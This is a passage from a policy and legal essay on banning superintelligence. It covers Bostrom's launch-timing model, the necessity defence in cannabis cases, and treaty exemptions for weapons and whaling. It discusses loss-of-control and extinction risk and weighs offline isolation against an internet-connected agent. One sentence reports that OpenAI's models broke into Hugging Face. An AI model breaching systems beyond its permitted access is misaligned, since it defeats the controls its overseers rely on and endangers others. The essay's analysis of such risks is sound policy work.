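These break-even risks are tiny because the benefit is so much smaller than the harm. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the benefit of superintelligence could be larger than the harm. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure disease and reverse ageing.

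The paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states its main restriction. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then beats never launching if

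(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability of failure. The answer is any x below 97 percent.

The test for a single claim gives the same result. People would have 40 more years of life without the launch (A) and 1,400 if it succeeds (B), so success adds 1,360 years, while failure takes away the 40 (H). The benefit per person is 34 times the harm, which is why Bostrom's break-even risk is so high. That risk depends heavily on the medical assumption, and would drop to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

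Bostrom's argument supports the hospitals much less than it may appear to. Their antitoxin would save thousands of people, whereas the benefit he describes would go to all 8 billion. An applicant with a single cure cannot rely on his 97 percent figure unless it shows that its particular use would bring forward the end of ageing and disease for everyone, a claim that few medical projects could support.

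#### When to launch

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets the launch date vary. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying meanwhile. His equations imply that life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (one in 40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (one in 1,400), and s the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the launch should come at a risk of about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the wait is a little over nine years. Starting from 20 percent, it is about eight months. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can shorten it because there is little to wait for.

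The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If only length of life matters, a preference for sooner benefits makes the best date later, because distant centuries count for less. The same preference can make it earlier if life after launch would also be much better. The best date is later for people who value their first extra decades more than their last ones. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. If so, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide release.

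In one version of the model, developers test the system during the pause and launch it when the results are good enough, which resembles a licensing regime. The tests usually cannot tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they can identify a terrible system. That is useful when the break-even risk is about 19 percent, but it would be almost no help to an authority enforcing a limit of 1.25 in a million.

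An earlier model by Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggested that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even riskier gambles, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them. Waiting may also carry risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose existing systems remain a hazard while it pauses to do safety research, so a month's pause is worthwhile only if the protection it gives later development outweighs the risk from those systems during that month. The same problem applies to a barred system on a company's servers.

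#### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation misjudges what most people want. He thinks most would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about people not yet born. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, since surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating.

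Readers raised similar points in comments on a copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Some argued that the person-affecting assumption decides the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one part of a more plausible position implies, not endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He also noted, correctly, that voters and governments put little weight on people in the distant future, though it does not follow that they would be indifferent to extinction.

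One reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would sacrifice 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example that starts at 50 percent risk, this change lengthens the wait before launch from about nine years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. Bostrom's case for an early launch therefore depends on giving future generations less weight than many people would accept.

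Another reader observed that the simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would approve of the second, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

Bostrom acknowledges that the sick and the old have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore tend to accept more risk. In the hospitals' case, the interests of dying patients similarly conflict with those of a healthy public, and a simple total of lives does not show this conflict.

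Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. He thinks permission tied to safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it would be hard to write sensible criteria precisely enough. His argument establishes that keeping a system switched off causes a loss, possibly a very large one, but not that a regulator should accept a double-digit risk of extinction on behalf of people who would refuse it.

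### Whether specialised AI can supply the cures

Bostrom's argument would be much weaker if safer systems could deliver the same medicine. ControlAI states that specialised AI advances science and medicine, and that the UK can secure the benefits while regulating the most powerful systems. The futurist David Wood also says that restricted AI can deliver the humanitarian benefits that leaders hope for. These claims matter even if they don't hold for every disease, because each advance in lawful tools raises A in the test and leaves less for a barred system to add.

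Results from 2025 gave the claim considerable support. In January, Susana Vázquez Torres and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had designed proteins that neutralise toxins from the venom of cobras and related snakes. The proteins protected mice from lethal doses. The team used RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model that anyone can download. These results are close to what the hospitals want, so their opponents would be right to ask why such a tool isn't enough.

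Specialised AI systems had also helped develop a drug that was tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI tools to choose the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of the drug with 71 participants. Over 12 weeks, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety.

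General-purpose models contributed more to planning research. In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model. Asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, the system proposed the mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. The team's earlier work had supplied an important clue, but the system still saved a step that had taken human researchers years.

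The clearest evidence on how general-purpose and specialised AI work together came from the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025. Agents based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, took different scientific roles in a research team. They chose specialised protein models, combined them into a design process and produced 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory tests found two that bound better to recent variants. The general model still relied on the specialised ones, but it did work that would otherwise have needed several experts.

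On this record, specialised AI can supply a large share of the medical gains, and general models add speed and coordination. A ban limited to superintelligence would have allowed all of these projects. The tighter computation cap in MIRI's draft treaty would probably have required approval to train a new model of GPT-4o's class. General models have improved quickly, so an applicant may be able to show that a newer one can do what the specialised tools of 2025 could not. Until an applicant shows this, the authority has little reason to assume that only a barred system can help.

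A more serious gap in the argument is that a specialised tool, though less likely to escape human control, may be just as useful to a poisoner. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins. Software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of the rewritten versions until the developers updated it. The hospitals' agent belongs in this category, so narrow AI may not be a safe substitute for it, even if it can be a good substitute for superintelligence.

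Bostrom accepts that medical progress from specialised AI would strengthen the case for waiting. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence only after 50 more years of safety work. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, and he warns that clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. A LessWrong reader complained that he examined this possibility without estimating its probability, although it is the main alternative to his proposal. The complaint is fair and applies to ControlAI too, because both sides need a forecast of what lawful medicine will achieve and neither provides one.

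### Harms that no benefit could offset

Some opponents of superintelligence would not weigh its benefits at all. Clause 7(3) of the UK draft takes this approach, since under it intended benefits do not excuse the main offence. One reason to exclude extinction from the weighing is that ordinary regulation depends on correcting mistakes. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug and compensate its victims, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Another reason is that the risk is hard to measure. If no one knows whether it is one in a million or one in 100, an expected-value calculation can support almost any decision.

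Decker objects that nobody treats risk to others this way in daily life. People drive to work even though they might run someone over, and talk to friends even though they might pass on a fatal infection. Decker concludes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that risking other people's deaths "cannot itself be the end of the argument". The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* similarly disputes that the possibility of extinction means AI needs its own framework, and argues for applying the tools that governments use for other policies.

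Häggström, a critic of the AI companies, would not object to a new model whose chance of ending civilisation was 1 in 10³⁰, which he considers lower than the chance of starting a global disaster by crossing a street. At one in a million he is much more worried, since the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, but he hesitates to forbid the risk on that calculation alone. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd results. If the harm includes the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's older estimates, the break-even risk for saving 10,000 lives falls from 1.25 in a million to one in a trillion, a standard no hospital could meet for anything it does.

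An exclusion therefore needs a cut-off, and people disagree widely about where to put it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not name his own limit, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Two percent is 16,000 times the break-even risk in the 10,000-life case and amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If a legislature let officials choose the cut-off, it would be leaving the whole decision to them.

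It could avoid some of this disagreement by basing the exclusion on the applicant's evidence. An authority would weigh benefits and harms in the usual way, but only after the applicant had given a convincing reason, such as physical isolation, why the use could not lead to extinction. Uses with only everyday risks would pass easily, which answers Decker's objection. Bostrom's objection would remain, because the authority could still refuse a system that would have saved a great many lives. It could consider the hospitals' request if their agent ran offline and only returned designs for a laboratory to check. If the agent needed to work for days with open internet access, the authority would turn them down, even at the height of the outbreak.

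## Pleading necessity after breaking the ban

If the authority turns the hospitals down, or the ban names no authority they can ask, someone may run the agent anyway and argue in court that the outbreak justified it. The UK draft provides no such beneficial-use defence, so the accused would have to rely on the general defence of necessity, under which a person may break the criminal law to prevent something worse. By 1500, English lawyers were already arguing on this basis that a prisoner could lawfully break out of a burning jail.

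### The elements of the plea

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, contains a generous version of the defence in section 3.02. The accused must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else. The encyclopedia article *Justification* reproduces the other conditions. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm the prohibition is meant to prevent, no other legal provision may deal with the specific situation, and a legislative purpose to exclude the plea must not "plainly appear".

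A judge or jury, not the accused, decides at trial which harm was greater, according to the treatise chapter *Model Penal Code*. An honest mistake about the need for the act does not always defeat the plea, but someone who judged the need recklessly cannot use the plea against a charge of recklessness. That limit matters because both the UK draft and the Sanders–Casar bill punish reckless conduct.

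Few American defendants can rely on the Code's exact wording. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that Congress and most states had refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the remaining states had added restrictions. Hawaii requires the harm to be "imminent" (Hawaii State Legislature, *Choice of evils*), and Delaware requires an emergency that arose through no fault of the defendant (Pocket Law, *Justification*).

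English law is narrower still. It usually treats the plea as duress of circumstances, which excuses people whom danger has left with no real choice. In *R v Martin* (1988), a disqualified driver took his son to work because his wife had threatened to kill herself if he didn't. The judges held that a jury should have considered whether he had good cause to fear that someone would die, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. In *Quayle & Ors v R* (2005), the Court of Appeal gathered the limits judges had since placed on the plea.

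| Element | Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | English duress of circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Any harm to the accused or another person, with no express need for imminence | Death or serious injury, expected almost at once, from a cause outside the accused |
| People in danger | Anyone | The accused, someone close to them, or someone for whose safety they reasonably feel responsible |
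| No lawful alternative | The accused must believe the act necessary | There must be no other escape that the accused could reasonably have taken |
| Lesser evil | The harm avoided must outweigh the harm behind the prohibition | The act must be reasonable and proportionate |
| Legislative decision | The plea fails if lawmakers plainly meant to exclude it | The plea fails if it would legitimise conduct contrary to a clear legislative scheme |

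English judges have occasionally allowed doctors a broader necessity defence. In 2000 they let surgeons separate conjoined twins to save one, although the operation was certain to kill the other. But in *Quayle* the Court of Appeal refused to derive a general principle from such medical cases.

### Medical necessity under drug bans

The closest precedents for a plea of medical benefit come from cannabis cases. California legalised medical marijuana in 1996, and the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative supplied patients who qualified under state law. Federal law still prohibited supplying the drug, so the federal government asked a court to stop the cooperative. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the trial judge should have considered medical necessity. The judge then allowed the cooperative to supply seriously ill patients who faced imminent harm and had no reasonable legal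 alternative.

The government appealed, asking in its *Brief for the Petitioner* (by Waxman, Ogden and colleagues) whether the Controlled Substances Act "forecloses" the defence. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), all eight justices who took part agreed that it does, at least for growing and distributing marijuana. Doyle (2003) explained to Congress in *Marijuana for Medical Purposes* that the decision depended on how the Act classifies drugs. Congress had put marijuana in Schedule I, a category for drugs with "no currently accepted medical use", and had allowed an exception for that category only for government-approved research. The Act did not mention necessity, but the justices inferred from this structure that Congress had already rejected the plea.

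The majority also doubted whether federal courts could ever recognise a necessity defence that Congress had not enacted. Justice Stevens, writing for three of the eight justices, objected that this went too far. He would have left open whether a seriously ill patient with no other way to avoid starvation or extraordinary suffering could plead necessity. On the majority's view, someone accused of breaking a federal AI ban might be unable to plead necessity even if the statute left room for it.

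Four years later, the English judges in *Quayle* heard several defendants' cases together. Barry Quayle, who had lost both legs below the knee, grew cannabis in his loft to relieve his pain. His prescribed sedatives knocked him out, and he feared he wouldn't hear his children at night. Anthony Taylor had flown in with 20.5 kilograms of cannabis for a London clinic that served about 700 patients, many of them with AIDS or multiple sclerosis. A jury had acquitted another man, Ditchfield, who gave cannabis to sick people for free.

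The court dismissed the appeals and ruled that necessity should not have been available to Ditchfield either. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act, ministers had reserved cannabis for research because they thought a general prohibition was in the public interest. The court inferred that ministers had already weighed the possible benefit to individual patients and found it insufficient. Allowing the plea would let unqualified people prescribe for themselves and others, creating a lawful market with no medical safeguards. The judges added that neither they nor juries were "well equipped" to decide when a clear policy should give way to individual hardship.

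The judges did not abolish the necessity defence for drug offences. They considered a pharmacist on an island who hands over a patient's regular medicine because a storm has cut off the only doctor. They left that case undecided, but distinguished it from the appeals because the pharmacist would be dealing with a single emergency, whereas the defendants had broken the law continually.

#### Why a finding on medical value closed the plea

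The necessity defense exists because legislators cannot foresee every emergency. A court asks what they would have accepted had they thought of the one before it. If they have already considered the same benefit and rejected it, the defense does not apply. A patient who pleads the medical value of cannabis then asks a jury to overrule the legislature on a question it has already decided, and if every patient could do that, the ban would stop working.

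The weakness of this reasoning is that the finding may be wrong or out of date. A House of Lords committee in 1998 and an independent inquiry in 2000 had recommended letting doctors prescribe cannabis. Quayle's pain specialist was sure it helped him. Irvine (2006), in *Case note*, called the court's requirements unrealistic for people who use cannabis as medicine. Britain let specialist doctors prescribe cannabis products in November 2018, 13 years after Quayle lost. The courts were probably right that they should not run drug policy, but the delay harmed patients.

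For an AI ban, the outcome depends on what lawmakers decide when they define the barred systems. Schedule I includes a finding about medical value, but a dangerous-capability threshold may include only a finding about danger. The hospitals could then argue that nobody has rejected the benefit they claim. Their argument would be much weaker if the statute also created a licensing office, because a court could infer that lawmakers wanted that office to weigh benefits against dangers. Clause 7(3) of the UK draft removes the doubt for deliberate development. A legislature that wants to keep the plea should be equally explicit, since the justices in *Oakland* found that Congress had excluded it without mentioning it.

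### Whether a constitution could force an exception

A constitutional right could override the legislature's finding. The leading US attempt to establish one for patients was *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get an experimental drug, and her father founded the Abigail Alliance. The group claimed that terminally ill adults with no approved options had a right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human safety trials. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two in 2007. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

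The majority applied a test from *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), under which the Constitution protects an unwritten right only if it is deeply rooted in American history and tradition. It found a long tradition of regulating drugs and no tradition of access to unproven ones. It also relied on *Oakland* to reject a comparison with necessity. Judge Judith Rogers replied in dissent that the law had long protected people's efforts to save their own lives, including by self-defence. They disagreed partly about how to describe the right, since a broad right to try to stay alive has a much longer history than a right to buy a particular kind of drug.

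Even if Rogers had won, her reasoning would help the hospitals only a little, because their agent could endanger strangers as well as patients. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider due-process challenges to AI licensing a negligible concern.

In Canada, a court can force a medical exemption. In 2000 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a cannabis ban with no medical exemption violated the right to liberty of Mr Parker, an epileptic who had no effective alternative to the drug. The court suspended its ruling for a year to give Parliament time to act and exempted Parker in the meantime. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the human-rights arguments for medical cannabis failed there. In *Quayle* the defendants relied on the right to respect for private life, and in 2006 another defendant relied on the ban on inhuman treatment, as the LCCSA's *R v Lee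 Altham* (2006) records.

#### Free speech

American developers have a stronger argument in free speech, although it does not depend on whether their systems are beneficial. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss. They think model weights will probably get no protection, because weights are instructions to a machine. Scher led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, so he has little reason to exaggerate the obstacles to a ban.

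Secrecy faces the greatest obstacle. If the government classified AI research, it would impose a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. To justify one, it has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

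Limits on releasing a model are easier to defend if they take the form of a licence. Mark and Scher list the safeguards a court would look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. They consider an outright moratorium riskier. If courts came to treat releasing a model as speech, a flat ban might have to become a licensing regime to survive. The government would then have trouble justifying refusals, because it could not prove a very small risk of catastrophe.

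The government would have precedents of its own, such as *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even peaceful training for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think AI help with biological weapons would fit that reasoning, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. They wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which government lawyers can now cite.

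None of this would help the hospitals much. They want to run an agent on the company's servers, which is hard to describe as speech, and First Amendment protection wouldn't depend on how useful the model is.

### The developer, the hospital and the doctor

If a statute makes it a crime to run a banned system and does not mention necessity or licences, the strength of a necessity plea in the toxin outbreak would depend heavily on who the defendant was.

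The developer would struggle to plead necessity in England, because it has no existing duty to the patients and the people it hopes to save may not even be ill yet. The trial judge in Taylor's case thought that even Taylor had too little responsibility for his clinic's patients. In 2001 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar plea from David Shayler, a former British intelligence officer who had disclosed secrets, partly because he could not identify the people he claimed to be protecting.

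American law based on the Code would give the company a better chance, because the Code does not expressly require imminence. The hard question is how to compare the harms. If the court weighs the lives the agent might save against the worst attack the ban is meant to prevent, the company loses. If it weighs them against only the danger that this use added, the company may win, since that danger was plausibly below the break-even risk. The Code refers to the harm that the law defining the offence seeks to prevent, and that wording fits either reading.

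A hospital that helps the company run the agent can name its patients and is plainly responsible for them. But it acts through a board, which may discuss the plan with lawyers for two weeks. It would be hard to argue that the board's will gave way under pressure, and the hospital could have used that time to ask the government for help. It would also keep using the agent for months, which makes its case look more like Taylor's clinic than the pharmacist on the island.

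An individual doctor has the best plea of necessity. Suppose a patient poisoned by an unusual form of the toxin will die within hours, and the hospital's laboratory has already made a dozen candidate proteins. The agent can predict in minutes which one is most likely to bind to the toxin, and no lawful tool can do so in time. The doctor runs the agent once. Her plea is strong because the danger is immediate, the patient is under her care, and one query adds very little risk.

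The doctor can't act alone, because the company switched the agent off after designation and someone there would have to turn it back on. If the law treats her act as justified, helping her is usually justified too. English duress of circumstances is closer to a personal excuse, so the engineer who restarts the agent would need his own excuse.

### What a verdict comes too late to do

A firm can't plan around a defence that a jury may or may not accept. The Court of Appeal heard of six earlier cases in which defendants who pleaded medical necessity for cannabis were acquitted, but other defendants with similar stories were convicted. With life imprisonment as a penalty under the UK draft, a company would be foolish to invest in medical work that relied on this defence. The Oakland cooperative did briefly have a judge's advance approval for its work, but only because the government had sued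 for an injunction instead of prosecuting.

A necessity plea also gives the regulator no information before the agent is used, when it would be most useful. A licence applicant has to disclose what the agent will do and who will monitor it, and the authority can demand changes. Someone who plans to break the ban has reason to hide the use until it is discovered, and other hospitals may repeat the same mistakes in the meantime.

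A trial can settle who was to blame for a single use that has ended, but an acquittal can't undo a release. If the company had published the agent's weights to help hospitals everywhere, other people would have copied them within hours. A court could find that the company had meant well, or even that it had been right, but that would not recall the copies or limit the continuing danger from them.

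### The case for a narrow plea

Supporters of the necessity defence can accept all of this and still want to keep it for the doctor. Nobody can apply for a defence, so a narrow one creates no office for companies to lobby and attracts no optimistic proposals. The threat of prison also deters people who aren't very sure of the need. Strict conditions address much of the concern raised in 1971 by Lord Denning, an English judge, who warned that necessity could "open the door to many excuses".

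A necessity plea is harder to defend where one mistake could be catastrophic. The people who act will tend to be those who most overestimate the need or underestimate the danger, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg have called the unilateralist's curse. If 20 companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an emergency justified running a banned system, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would do it. The plea would avoid most of this problem if it covered only a clinician's brief use of an existing system, and not training or release.

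A legislature could instead exclude the plea and trust prosecutors not to charge the doctor. The British government defended its cannabis policy this way in 2001, saying that police, prosecutors and courts could be sympathetic to genuine patients. A House of Lords committee complained that the results were inconsistent. Published guidance can reduce that inconsistency. In 2010 the chief prosecutor for England and Wales issued a list of factors for and against prosecuting people who help someone to die, after the Law Lords had required him to clarify his policy. Similar guidance on medical emergencies would help a hospital's lawyers judge the risk of prosecution, but it would not grant immunity.

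Governments can also withdraw such guidance. In a 2009 memo, David Ogden, whose name was on the government's brief against the Oakland cooperative, told federal prosecutors not to focus on patients who complied with state marijuana laws. A later administration rescinded the memo in 2018.

Lighter sentences are a poorer substitute. Quayle received four months in prison, suspended for six months, and Taylor two years, also suspended, with £7,500 in costs. Both were still convicted for conduct that many people thought humane. Leniency is not guaranteed either. In 2005 another man who had grown cannabis only for himself received six months, according to a summary of *Regina v Herridge*. A conviction could end a doctor's career even if the judge imposed no punishment, and under the UK draft the court would have to order the agent destroyed.

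The inquiry of 2000 suggested a better design for cannabis: a specific statutory defence for people treating certain medical conditions, with the burden of proof on the accused. Parliament never enacted it. The burden of proof matters even more for AI. In England, the prosecution must disprove necessity once the accused has raised enough evidence of it, which for AI might mean proving the size of a risk that nobody can measure. A defence on the inquiry's model could put the burden on the doctor instead, and could require her to report the use to the authority within a day. The company would still have to decide, long before any such emergency, whether it could lawfully keep the agent ready for her.

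## Exemptions for medical, scientific and peaceful purposes

An exemption could answer the company's question before any outbreak starts. If the ban exempts medical countermeasures, the company can keep the agent ready, and the doctor can use it without asking permission or risking prosecution. Several treaties on dangerous materials and activities have such a clause. People with other purposes may also claim the exemption, so how well it works depends heavily on who checks the claims and what they can measure.

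### Chemical weapons and the one-tonne ceiling

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A state could claim a peaceful intention for any chemical, so the condition on types and quantities protects against abuse, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty.

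The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that are dangerous as weapons and have few peaceful uses. It includes the nerve agent sarin, but also chlormethine, a nitrogen mustard that doctors use to treat a skin lymphoma. The limits below come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Who may hold or make Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purposes | Limit | International check |
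|---|---|---|---|
| A whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Declarations and inspections |
| Its single small-scale facility | All four | The national tonne, in reaction vessels of up to 100 litres | Declaration and inspection |
| One other protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Declaration and inspection |
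| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Declaration and inspection |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | None |

A quantity ceiling prevents only harms that need more than the permitted amount. The one-tonne ceiling is meant to prevent military stockpiles. Eight states had declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them, so a country within the limit has far less than a military stockpile. It could still have enough for a terrorist attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin.

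A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. It then reports each year's production and, before the next year begins, forecasts what the facility will make and why. The UK sent its forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, according to its *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. At the facilities with a 10 kg limit, inspectors check that staff make only the declared chemicals, that nobody diverts them, and that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". Inspectors can check all three from an inventory, without judging anyone's intentions.

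At the end of 2024, there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each (OPCW, 2025). They visited only 3 percent of ordinary chemical plants and spent about eight inspector-days on each visit. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in the 200 industrial inspections, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

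But inspectors mostly see what a state declares. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and later amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility and four research facilities that it had left out. Large undeclared stocks became known only after the government fell in December 2024. The treaty lets a member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in 2024.

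Outside inspection also needs funding. In November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because of missing US payments, and planned to pause operational activities in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

Riot control agents such as tear gas have no quantity ceiling. They are not on any schedule, and law enforcement is a permitted purpose, so members can hold them openly, and 137 had declared that they did by the end of 2024. The treaty forbids their use as a method of warfare, but two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line in September 2024. In November 2026, the UK accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session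 of the Conference of the States Parties*. A stock held lawfully for the police can easily supply an army, and its size alone is little evidence of how it will be used.

The rules for Schedule 1 caused a different problem. A state must normally give 30 days' notice before it sends one of these chemicals abroad, which delayed shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to calibrate their tests. Members agreed to accept notice at the time of transfer for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, two and a half years after the treaty came into force.

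### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to hold biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test resembles the one for chemicals, but the treaty sets no maximum quantities and has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation.

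The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Much of the weapons work took place inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

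Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and could expose companies' trade secrets and the country's biodefence work. The objection had some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a limit in grams would mean little when a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from one vial within days.

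But the alternative has been to rely on what states choose to report. In a paper introduced by CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argued that a stronger convention would eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals, though they thought one unlikely in the near term. AI may make verification a larger task. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures must cover.

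### Scientific whaling

The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Under an exemption in Article VIII of the Commission's 1946 founding treaty, a government may permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The treaty also allows the sale of the meat.

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA, the following season. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, which roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales to 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee reviewed the plan first but could only comment. The Japanese government therefore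 set the quota, issued the permit and judged whether the purpose was scientific.

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling programme JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled that the purpose of a state's whaling programme "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation, including the scale of killing, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test is objective because it does not depend on officials' private motives. A programme could pass even if an official hoped it would support the whaling industry, provided that the research alone justified the number of whales killed.

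The court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that JARPA II failed the test. The judges accepted that the programme broadly involved research and that some of the data could be obtained only by killing whales. But Japan had not shown that it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace part of the catch, and it gave little justification for its sample sizes. Whalers had caught 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and no humpbacks in any season, yet Japan neither revised the targets nor explained how the research could still succeed. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

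Judge Yusuf objected that reviewing a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* also finds it inconsistent to call the programme scientific research and then deny that the killing was for purposes of research. His first point would be stronger if the Committee had been able to refuse a permit. The court found that Japan had complied with its duty to submit the plan for review, which shows how little that duty achieved. As for the alleged inconsistency, a programme can collect real data and still kill far more animals than the data require.

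Japan ended JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. The International Whaling Commission adopted the court's test for its own reviews in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014). In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes over marine living resources from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Two months later its fleet sailed to the Antarctic under a new programme with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, although an expert panel had found that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill any. Japan left the Commission in June 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

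The new minke quota was 61 percent lower than the old one, so the ruling did some good. But it came 27 years after the first permits, and the government that wanted the whales continued to issue permits.

### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

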